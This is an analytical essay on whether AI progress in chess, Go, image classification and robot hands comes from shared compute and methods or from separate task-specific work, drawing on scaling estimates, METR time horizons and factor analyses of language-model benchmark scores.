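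Companies typically train the robots in their published demonstrations by having a person steer a robot through the same 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, while a network learns to copy it. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson estimates that this gives a precision of 1 to 3 centimetres, with little control of individual fingers and no sense of touch. That is enough to fold towels, so folding them is little evidence that a robot can do tasks that require more. Holson has proposed harder tests that any eight-year-old can pass, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

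One way to express the dispute is to ask how the failure rate changes with the number of demonstrations, n:

failure rate = E + c × n^(−α)

Here c and α describe how quickly more data reduces failures, and E is the failure rate that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. If E is close to 0, robots mainly need more data. With an illustrative α of 0.3, a policy that fails 71% of the time, like the best one on HandsOn, would then need about 700 times as much data to fail 10% of the time. If E is 0.4, no amount of the same kind of data would bring the failure rate below 40%.

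| Result | Diagnosis it would favour |
|---|---|
| Hands trained on video alone do Holson's tasks reliably in independent tests | Robots lacked data |
| Failures level off as demonstrations without touch increase, then fall when researchers add touch to the same network | Robots lacked a sense |
| Adding touch barely helps existing policies, but a system that learns plans does much better with the same data | Robots lacked a learning method |
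| People who steer the same hand remotely, with good feedback, fail as often as the trained policy | The hand itself is the limit |

The two sides also disagree about timing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2025 that useful humanoid robots were a few years away, while Brooks wrote in September that even minimally dexterous ones were more than ten years from profitable use, according to Scientific American. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that robot companies use for training and Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

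Brooks could be right about touch and the shared-progress view could still hold. If an ordinary transformer became dexterous once it had good touch data, the learning method would be the same one that works for text and pictures, and only the sensors and recordings would be specific to hands. But even if the companies are right about data, progress in Go would help little in forecasting robotics, because a Go program makes its own examples.

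## Whether the four fields improved together

Even if robot hands lack recordings of touch, cheaper chips should have helped them somewhat, as they helped chess, Go and image classification. If compute and general methods are the main source of progress, the four fields should speed up and slow down together as these change, though plotting four curves on one chart isn't enough to test this.

### Three sources of improvement

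The progress on a task i over some period is roughly

gain_i = s_i × g_i + m_i + w_i

Here g_i is the growth, in doublings, of the compute that developers use for the task, and s_i is the task's sensitivity to compute, the points each doubling adds. The gain from methods that also help other tasks is m_i, and the gain from work on this task alone is w_i. On the shared-progress view, compute and shared methods supply most of the gain on every task, while on the separate-problems view most of it comes from w_i.

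Two curves can run parallel for quite different reasons, as in this invented example:

| | From compute | From shared methods | From task-specific work | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 40 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Task B | 5 | 5 | 40 | 50 |

Two tasks with little in common can show the same straight line on a chart. Curves can also move apart when they have exactly the same cause, as when each doubling of compute adds 100 points on one task and 10 on another and nothing else changes. Years of sudden change can help show whether tasks share a cause, as can experiments that run an old program on new hardware.

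The sources of progress interact, so real gains don't split as neatly as the formula suggests. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) quotes an email from Yann LeCun about the 2012 ImageNet contest, where Geoffrey Hinton's team got 15% of the pictures wrong and everyone else got 25% wrong. LeCun credits a well-established kind of convolutional network, extremely efficient code for graphics chips, and eight months of trying tricks and settings. The fast code let one machine train a model in about a week, so it could finish about 35 runs in eight months. If training had taken ten weeks, it could have finished three. Computing speed and human work produced the ten-point gain together, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

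### How the choice of units changes the picture

ImageNet results improved at a roughly constant rate from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012, when measured by the negative logarithm of the error rate, −log₂(error). In percentages, progress seemed to be levelling off by 2016, partly because of the unit. If the error rate halves every year from 32%, accuracy rises by 16 points, then 8, then 4, while −log₂(error) rises by 1 each year.

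Neither unit is the true measure of progress. Grace points out that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by some other. If a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating grows linearly. She suggests choosing a measure based on what people care about. In machine translation, for example, gaining a percentage point of accuracy at 90% arguably improves the software's usefulness much more than gaining one at 30%.

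Charts that compare chess with image classification often mix two kinds of scale. Elo is logarithmic. From the formula for expected scores,

expected score / (1 − expected score) = 10^(d/400)

so a steady gain of 50 points a year multiplies this ratio, the odds, by about 1.33 every year. Percentage accuracy is not logarithmic, but converting it to odds makes the comparison fairer. A rise from 50% to 55% accuracy increases the odds of a right answer from 1 to about 1.2, whereas a rise from 90% to 95% increases them from 9 to 19.

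Even when progress is measured in odds, doubling the odds of beating last year's chess program is not comparable to doubling the odds of naming a dog's breed correctly. Wrong labels also limit how far the measured error on ImageNet can fall. The shape of a curve is therefore poor evidence on its own. Sudden bends are somewhat better evidence, because a large enough jump shows up in any reasonable unit.

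### When neural networks reached each field

Deep neural networks reached the four fields in different years, so their arrival gives a rough test of whether the fields move together.

| Field | Arrival | Effect on the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012 | A sharp break, with 15% error against 25% for the other entrants |
| Go | 2016 | Fast gains after a slowdown, close to what one forecaster had expected in 2011 |
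| Top chess engines | 2017 to 2020 | Stockfish's network added about 90 Elo points, less than two years of progress at the historical rate |
| Robot hands | 2018 | Unknown, because there is no comparable earlier record |

Speech recognition had a jump like the one in image recognition around 2011. But by early 2017, neural networks had not clearly sped up progress in answering questions or recognising paraphrases, and the evidence on machine translation was mixed. Large language models transformed work on language only later.

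Go programs began improving faster before AlphaGo's famous match. Miles Brundage's article for the Future of Life Institute describes two rival programs that had already improved by adding neural networks. Zen19X briefly reached 7 dan on a popular Go server in January 2016. Facebook's darkfmcts3 held 5 dan, having gained two or three ranks in a few months, when the long-run pace in Go was about one rank a year. Yet this burst followed several slow years. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the long-run trend and predicted superhuman play within four years, and he was off by only one year. Neural networks may therefore have done more to keep Go on that trend than to speed it up.

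Deep learning took longer still to succeed in chess. Giraffe, a 2015 engine that used deep learning, had a rating of about 2,400, roughly the level of engines from the late 1990s. Neural networks became competitive at the top level only after DeepMind combined them with its own kind of search and Stockfish's developers adopted a network small enough to work with their engine's search.

Chess had also made a jump that the other fields did not share. On the rating lists that Grace examined, the best engines improved sharply in 2008, when the program Deep Rybka 3 appeared, then hardly improved until 2013. Image recognition made its leap during that pause. The maintainers of some lists changed their methods in those years, which may explain part of the pause in chess, but there is no sign that the two fields sped up together.

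Supporters of the shared-progress view can answer that each field adopted neural networks once it had enough compute and data. This is plausible for Go, where a strong program needed far more computation than earlier developers had, but it is easy to say in hindsight. The dates are consistent with a shared method that spread slowly and needed a different amount of extra work in each field. Someone who saw the ImageNet result in 2012 would have been right to expect neural networks in Go, but would have had little basis for predicting the year or the size of the gain in chess.

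### What compute contributed to chess and Go

Chess and Go have the longest records. Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs about one stone of handicap a year for three decades. In both games, hardware seems to account for about half of the progress, although the estimates for chess are very noisy. Doubling the compute of a Go program added around 100 Elo points, but the gains were smaller at higher levels. In the middle of the range, a program beat a copy of itself with half the compute about 65% of the time.

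Grace's six areas also include factoring large numbers and simulating physics. Across the six, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, or a third to a half of the total progress. These areas may not be typical, because people tend to keep good records of problems on which programs improve. Still, if half of the progress in chess and Go comes from hardware that anyone can buy, that supports the shared-progress view. The other half could come from shared methods or from work on each game.

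The effects of hardware and software are hard to separate in the jump of 2008, because the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved some programs on its rating list to much faster computers at about the time that Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. Two other lists, which had not changed their hardware, also show a large jump, so the faster computers probably don't explain all of it. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points when the computers changed, and the jump on that list was larger than the jump on the others by roughly the same amount. The new hardware therefore probably accounted for about 120 points of the Swedish jump, and the new program accounted for the rest.

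Long-run comparisons of performance and compute have the same problem. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examines the effect of computing power on chess, Go and three economically important applications. In such comparisons, the gains attributed to compute include those from any algorithms that improved alongside the hardware. Suppose compute doubles every year and each doubling adds 25 Elo points, while better algorithms add another 25 a year. Ratings plotted against doublings of compute would fall on a straight line with a slope of 50 points per doubling, even though compute contributed only half of that.

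Running an old program on new hardware avoids this. *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. Over those eight years, affordable processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. With eight times the compute, the old version gained 189 Elo points. That closed 50% of the gap between the two versions if the gap is 379 points, or 30% if it is 631. The larger figure may be too high, because tests between versions of the same program exaggerate the differences. The old version needed about 32 times the compute to match the new one.

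The 2021 version already had a neural network, so the comparison includes the biggest recent change of method in computer chess. Even so, compute accounts for a share of the improvement close to Grace's estimate of half. Another analysis, by Adamczewski in 2022, held clock speed fixed and found hardware roughly twice as important as software. Together these estimates put compute's contribution somewhere between a third and two thirds, too wide a range to say whether compute or software matters more.

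Brundage examined the same issue for AlphaGo. DeepMind had tested the program at two seconds per move on hardware ranging from 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip to 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. With no change in the algorithm, its rating rose from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. The number of graphics chips doubled about eight times over that range, so the rating rose by at least 100 points per doubling, close to what Grace had found for earlier Go programs.

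The smallest AlphaGo would have ranked only slightly above the best earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps not above the latest Zen. Much of AlphaGo's apparent leap therefore came from a larger computer. Brundage also wanted to adjust for effort, since DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people, while individuals, pairs or small university groups had written most earlier Go programs. In the formula, g and w jumped together for Go because one company had invested heavily in the game.

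### Compute, data and algorithms in image classification

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that few studies have measured algorithmic progress in machine learning. The most detailed estimate for images comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They fitted a model to the published results of ImageNet classifiers:

accuracy ≈ σ(C) × σ(D)

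The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, so a shortage of either holds accuracy down. Effective compute grows when developers use more computation and also when algorithms improve:

C = constant + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

With these values, algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given C in ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to many resampled versions of the data and got an average of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Better algorithms mainly reduced the compute a classifier needed and had no clearly measurable effect on how much data it needed.

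The researchers divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each improvement's contribution over every order in which the improvements could have come. Suppose a classifier is 60% accurate, and more compute alone would raise that to 70%, a better algorithm alone to 65%, and both together to 85%. Compute adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 15. The algorithm adds 5 if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its share is 10. This method handles the interaction between the two consistently, but it is still a convention.

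The shares depend heavily on which classifiers one compares. Hinton's team won with AlexNet in 2012. ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L are later convolutional networks, and ViT-e is a large vision transformer.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | None |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms mattered more in the early years, while compute and data mattered more later. Erdil and Besiroglu got similar results whether they measured the gains in log odds or percentages.

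The choice of accuracy target matters much more. Their estimates imply that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves about every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halves every 0.7 months. An early design might need almost unlimited compute to reach 88%, so nearly all the credit goes to the better algorithm. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as the target and found a longer halving time of 16 months. A claim that algorithms improve faster in one field than in another can therefore depend on how hard a target researchers chose for each.

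The shares for chess, Go and image classification are consistent with substantial contributions from both compute and algorithms, which is some support for a shared cause. But "algorithms" in these studies combines m and w, the two terms in dispute. A faster way to train any network and a trick that works only on photographs both count as algorithmic progress. In Wu's tests of KataGo, a rare attempt to separate the two, general improvements saved more training than Go-specific ones.

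Algorithms outside machine learning have improved at different rates, which is a reason not to expect the same pace in all four fields. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2021 survey by Sherry and Thompson, which drew on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 papers. Around half of the algorithm families it covered had improved little or not at all. The rest typically improved as fast as hardware or faster, at least on problems of moderate size. A problem without better algorithms would still benefit from faster chips, but it would fall steadily behind the others.

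Nobody has made a comparable estimate for robot hands. In OpenAI's experiments, more simulated experience improved one hand's performance, which is evidence that s is above zero for that task. But there is no long series of scores, and OpenAI's rerun of its block-turning program on the following year's robot suggested that keeping the hardware fixed is difficult.

### The same unit across many fields

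METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried to put different fields on one scale. Its unit is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half of the time. Leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × log₂(h/t)))

where h is the horizon and k describes how quickly longer tasks become harder. On METR's software tasks, k averages about 0.6. A system with a horizon of one hour should then succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks and 65% of half-hour tasks.

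In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks and, by a different method, for Tesla's driving software.

| Field | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, contest mathematics | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
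| Tesla self-driving | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not applicable |

Progress was exponential or faster in every field where METR could estimate a trend, but the rates differ too much for this to be strong evidence of shared progress. A horizon that doubles every 4 months grows about 33,000-fold in five years, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold. Software, science and mathematics have similar rates, but they share more than compute. The tests in all three are run on largely the same language models, so a better model should raise all those scores at once. Tesla's software is a separate system with its own data, and it improved much more slowly.

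The slow trend for driving is weak evidence, though. METR took it from a website that combines surveys with data from apps, where drivers record how far the car went before a person had to take over. METR converted miles into minutes by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. Drivers may switch the system on only when they expect it to work well. Tesla's rival Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data, but METR thinks it is probably far ahead, so Tesla's trend may not represent the field.

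Other parts of the comparison rest on rough estimates too. Many benchmarks have no record of how long people take, and the researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on one set of mathematics problems. On the video benchmarks, longer videos were barely harder for the models, so METR could not calculate a sensible horizon. METR adds that people may tend to build benchmarks for tasks that AI is about to get better at, which would make fast progress look more universal than it is.

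The written results include neither board games nor robot hands. METR's appendix lists 18 simulated robot-arm tasks from the RLBench benchmark among its sources, but the discussion gives no horizon or trend for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last extended in May 2026, covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and still refers readers to the earlier work for other fields. By then the best models were near the limits of what the method could measure even in software, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

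Chess shows that results from a single field can be misleading. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, one of the two researchers behind the ImageNet estimates, of what a similar analysis would have found if METR had chosen chess as its task. Programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, and modern engines would have horizons of decades. The conversion from Elo ratings to human working time is speculative, and nobody has measured how well people play when they can think about a game for years. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because the chess programs of the early 1990s played very well and still could not do an hour of any other work.

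A rough calculation for manipulation gives the opposite result. The human demonstrations for HandsOn last about 11 seconds on average, and the best policy trained on all 50 core tasks succeeded in 29.1% of attempts. With METR's formula and k = 0.6, this corresponds to a horizon of about four seconds. The value of k comes from software tasks, and people probably work faster with their own hands than when they steer a simulated hand, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as long. Language models already had horizons of hours on software, and getting from four seconds to even two hours would take more than ten doublings. How long that will take depends on the doubling time for robot hands, which nobody has measured.

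## What correlated benchmark scores show

Dexterous manipulation has no long record of scores, so trends over time can't settle whether it shares a source of progress with the other fields. Researchers can also compare many systems at once to see whether those that do well on one test do well on the others. Language models do show this pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that a single dimension accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores across twelve benchmarks. Correlated scores can have several causes, so this apparently strong support for the shared-progress view is not conclusive.

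### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Researchers rescale each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that Elo ratings and percentages count equally. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.

Factor analysis tries to explain these correlations with a few hidden scores. In the simplest version, each model has one hidden score g, and its result on benchmark j is

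z_j = λ_j × g + e_j

The loading λ_j describes how strongly benchmark j depends on g. The term e_j covers everything else, including luck and any skill that only benchmark j requires. If g has a standard deviation of 1 and the e terms are uncorrelated with g and with one another, the correlation between benchmarks j and k is λ_j × λ_k. Three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 therefore have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

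Researchers calculate the loadings from the correlations. Here the square of the first loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so g accounts for 81% of the variance on the first benchmark. Real correlations never fit this exactly, so researchers use a computer to find the loadings that fit best, and may add a second or third factor to explain what is left. If one factor has substantial loadings on all the tests, they call it a general factor.

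Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the columns that captures the most variance. This average is called the first component, and its eigenvalue measures how much variance it captures. With p benchmarks, the eigenvalue divided by p is the component's share of the total variance. If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component's eigenvalue is 1 + (p − 1)r. For twelve benchmarks and r = 0.79, it is 9.69, or 81% of the variance.

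### What a general factor means

The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the general factor in 1904, after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The first component of people's test scores typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Krakauer separates two claims that people often confuse: that a single number summarises the correlated scores well, and that a single ability causes the correlations. The statistics can establish only the first claim.

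In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed how a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small skills, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Two tests will have about 36 skills in common, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. Every pair of tests will correlate like this, so factor analysis will find a strong general factor. In another theory, mutualism, separate abilities help one another develop, which also makes them correlate.

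Each explanation has a counterpart in AI. Companies may give one model more compute than another, which makes it better at everything. Models may learn thousands of unrelated skills from overlapping collections of text, as in Thomson's account. Or training on one subject may help with another, as in mutualism. A general factor is therefore compatible even with Hanson's picture of many separate tools, as long as most tests need many of the same tools.

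Pooling models from different years can also produce a general factor. In an invented example, four models a year take two tests. Each model scores five points above or below the year's average on each test, and the four models cover every combination of above and below.

| Year | Scores of the four models on tests A and B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (35, 35), (35, 45), (45, 35), (45, 45) | 0 |
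| 2 | (45, 45), (45, 55), (55, 45), (55, 55) | 0 |
| 3 | (55, 55), (55, 65), (65, 55), (65, 65) | 0 |
| All three | All twelve pairs | 0.73 |

Within any year, a model's score on test A does not help predict its score on test B. Across all twelve models, the yearly averages of 40, 50 and 60 contribute 66.7 to the covariance of the two tests and to the variance of each. The five-point differences from those averages add 25 to each variance and nothing to the covariance. The correlation is therefore 66.7/91.7, or 0.73, and the first component accounts for 86% of the variance. Subtracting each year's average reduces the correlation to 0 and the first component's share to 50%, the lowest possible with two tests.

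The two averages may have risen for the same reason or for different ones. Subtracting the yearly averages removes the trend in either case, so it shows whether the tests are related among models from the same year, but not whether the trend had a common cause.

### Twelve benchmarks in July 2026

Zhu analysed a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. Each row is a configuration, meaning one model at one reasoning setting. Of 548 configurations, 421 had enough scores to include, but the main results, including the 79.4%, come from the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Eight benchmarks cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding, physics and following instructions. The other four, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid or multi-step work, such as professional assignments and banking requests.

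Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method compares the real table with random tables of the same size and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of those from the random tables. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the random level of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its random level of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor.

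Release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on this factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then repeated the analysis after removing each benchmark's straight-line trend over time. To compare the two analyses, Zhu extracted three factors in each and measured the first one's share of the variance that the three explained together, because a single factor's share would always be 100%. Removing the trends lowered this share from 74.5% to 59.6%.

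The drop of 14.9 points just missed the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the true drop could be zero or very large. When Zhu kept only one row per underlying model (89 rows), the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points. A measure that changes this much with a small change in the sample is not very reliable. But parallel analysis still found one factor after Zhu removed the trend, so the correlations don't arise only because newer models beat older ones.

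Zhu also tested in two ways whether the four economic benchmarks measure something the other benchmarks don't, and the results differed. The structural test looked for a separate factor on which the economic benchmarks have high loadings, and parallel analysis found none. A separate economic factor appeared only when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, and even then the factors were strongly correlated.

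In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, once using their plain average and once using three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Using three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055, so the improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

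The tests can give different results because a pattern much too weak to count as a second factor in the structural test can still improve a prediction slightly. To count, a second factor needed an eigenvalue of 1.57, or about 13% of all the variance in the table. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specifically economic. The result holds for the two linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but the plain average did better with two methods based on decision trees.

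Zhu's results support a view between one ability and many, since a single factor accounts for most of the differences among these models and a few more factors account for a little more. It is unclear whether compute explains the first factor, because Zhu had training compute for only 58 models. Among those, adjusting for both compute and date did not shrink the first factor more than adjusting for date alone, probably because later models also tend to use more compute.

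### The link with model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, could examine model size more directly because the study used 4,395 open models with public parameter counts. The models had been tested on 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. Correlations between tasks averaged 0.64 but varied widely. Two tasks about looking up the properties of listed objects correlated at 0.93, while a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at 0.11.

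Kearns fitted a curve of score against model size for each task and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of 19. Model size explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task.

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. He proposes a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. It predicted scores on held-out tasks better than a method based on principal components. His criticism is fair if the aim is to measure ability, but in his own figures much of the correlation remains after adjusting for model size. Some of that remaining correlation could come from compute, since developers can train two AI models of the same size on very different amounts of text.

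On the shared-progress view, compute drives improvement on many tasks, so a general factor should grow with model size. Kearns treats the link between the factor and size as a contaminant, but in the dispute about progress, that link is evidence of a shared cause for these language tasks. Adjusting for size therefore removes part of the effect that the view describes.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link in individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the same public leaderboard. It compared six possible structures for the leaderboard's six benchmarks. The misfit column measures how badly each structure reproduces the correlations between questions. The last column is the chance that the structure rates a correct answer as more likely to be right than an incorrect one, tested on answers not used to fit it.

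| Structure | Misfit (lower is better) | Correct ranking of unseen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus six correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

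Hardy and colleagues prefer a model with one general ability and six unrelated specific ones, which did well on both measures. A model with six unrelated abilities and no general one predicted unseen answers equally well, so the evidence for a general ability comes from the correlations rather than from better prediction.

In a further analysis that adjusted for each model's submitter and tuning, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the general ability by 1.05 units. It raised the specific ability for MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, by 0.52 and changed the other five specific abilities by between −0.08 and 0.13. Models tuned to follow instructions in a chat format had a specific ability 1.82 higher on a test of following instructions and 1.03 lower on a test of reasoning about stories. So even among language models, some differences come from tuning that helps one kind of task and may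 harm another.

There is less evidence than the large samples suggest. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries are tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Fifty slightly altered copies of one model provide little more information than a single copy. This applies to Kearns's study too, since his models come from the same leaderboard.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

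Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes as developers try new approaches. He collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen models had complete scores on the five benchmarks with the best coverage, and the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in those scores. Removing the trend over time reduced this to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive.

Krakauer then compared periods on four benchmarks. The first component's share was 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for those released in the next six months, and 64% for those released afterwards, when reasoning models arrived. He attributes the decline to developers pursuing more varied designs, but the three periods contain only eight, seven and four models. Parallel analysis is impossible with four models and four benchmarks, and he accepts that the second factor he sees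 in the last period is unconfirmed.

Some of the decline also has a simpler explanation, which is that by 2024 the best models were close to full marks on several of these benchmarks. When most scores fall between 88% and 92%, small errors in the test affect the order of the models, and correlations with other tests weaken even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

Krakauer also concludes that models gain on one kind of task at the expense of another, because after he subtracts the general component from the scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative and the average correlation is −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. If a model scores 60 and 50 on two tests, subtracting its average of 55 leaves +5 and −5, and the remainders have opposite signs for every model. With five tests that have equal weights and equally large remainders,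 the average correlation must be −1/4, which is close to his result. The way the tests group together is more informative, since the remainders for contest mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at +0.59.

### Why studies count from one factor to eight

Earlier studies, several of which Zhu summarises, had already found a strong general factor but disagreed about what other factors there were. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found one general factor, which had a correlation of about 0.6 with the number of parameters, and they thought it showed achievement rather than intelligence. Also in 2024, Ruan and colleagues used a few principal components to predict how models would do on other tasks. In 2025 Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale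 built from 38 benchmarks, an approach close to that of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also settled on one factor, which left some correlations between particular tests unexplained. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight, and stresses that its analogy with human testing is mathematical, not cognitive. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed individual questions and interpreted three factors as quantitative reasoning, everyday common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three factors in tests of safe behaviour.

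| Study | Models | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 1 |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 benchmarks | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 1 |
| *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* | 5,055 | 858 questions | 3 |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 benchmarks | 3 |
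| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 1 |

Part of the disagreement comes from how factors are counted. *From Benchmarks to Skills* used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, along with a threshold for the total variance explained. An eigenvalue of 1 is 2.3% of the variance with 44 benchmarks but 20% with five, so Kaiser's rule keeps much weaker factors when there are more benchmarks. Rules can also differ on the same data, as in Zhu's, where parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule both keep one factor but a criterion that adds factors whenever they improve the fit enough keeps four.

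The number of models can also affect how many factors a study finds. For a random table with n models and p tests, the largest eigenvalue is roughly (1 + √(p/n))². This gives 1.83 for Zhu's table, close to the 1.79 that Zhu simulated, but only 1.14 for Kearns's. A pattern too weak to distinguish from noise among 96 models can therefore count as a factor among thousands.

The choice of tests may matter most. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, one factor explains just 47% of the variance. Four of the eight tests measure how strictly a model refuses requests. Two others, Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model resists popular misconceptions, form a second factor almost unrelated to strictness. The remaining two form a third factor that is only moderately related to it. Twelve tests of mathematics and science would show a stronger general factor than a mix of those tests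 and safety tests, even with the same models.

Many of these factor counts are compatible. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* argues against extra factors partly because they would be almost perfectly correlated. Three abilities that rise and fall together are much the same as one general ability with three small variations. The studies therefore agree more on the existence of a large common factor than on the number of smaller ones.

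### What the samples leave out

All of these studies sampled language models, and most of the tests use only text. None of the studies included Stockfish, KataGo, EVA-02 or a robot policy. A general factor among language models is therefore weak evidence about whether chess, Go, image classification and manipulation advance together.

Zhu's main analysis doesn't cover images. Zhu left out MMMU-Pro, the only benchmark on the leaderboard that combines images with text, because including it would have reduced the number of complete configurations from 96 to at most 66.

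In a small study that included images, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models puzzles adapted from psychological tests for people. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one visual reasoning test, which asks for the missing picture in a grid, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only a hint that visual reasoning is separate. In another test, where models searched boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images and 0.99 when it also received the information as text.

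Adding specialised programs to the existing tables wouldn't fix the problem, because a correlation needs systems with scores on both tests, and Stockfish, for example, would have only a chess score. Entering zeros for the missing scores would be worse. Four specialists that each score 100 on their own task and 0 on the other three produce a correlation of −0.33 between every pair of tasks, no matter how fast all four fields are improving.

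### A score table for the four tasks

A useful table would have several tests for each task, to separate skill at the task from the quirks of any one test. With three tests each for chess, Go, image classification and manipulation, it would have twelve columns. If tests of the same task correlate at 0.8, the result depends on how strongly tests of different tasks correlate.

| Correlation between different tasks | Share of the first component | Share of each of the next three | Factors by Kaiser's rule |
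|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 67% | 7% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 29% | 19% | 4 |

What the rows contain determines which meaning of "one progress" the table tests.

| Each row is | Each score comes from | Meaning it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A general model | The same trained model on all twelve tests | Shared system |
| A learning method with a fixed compute budget | A separate copy trained for each task | Shared method |
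| A year | The best system of that year for each test | Shared cause |

Scores for general models are the easiest to collect, since some of these models can already attempt all four tasks. But most of their manipulation scores would be so close to zero that they couldn't reliably show whether manipulation correlates with the other tasks. The table would need easier manipulation tests as well as hard ones. It would also need models from different base families, and enough models released at about the same time to compare with each other.

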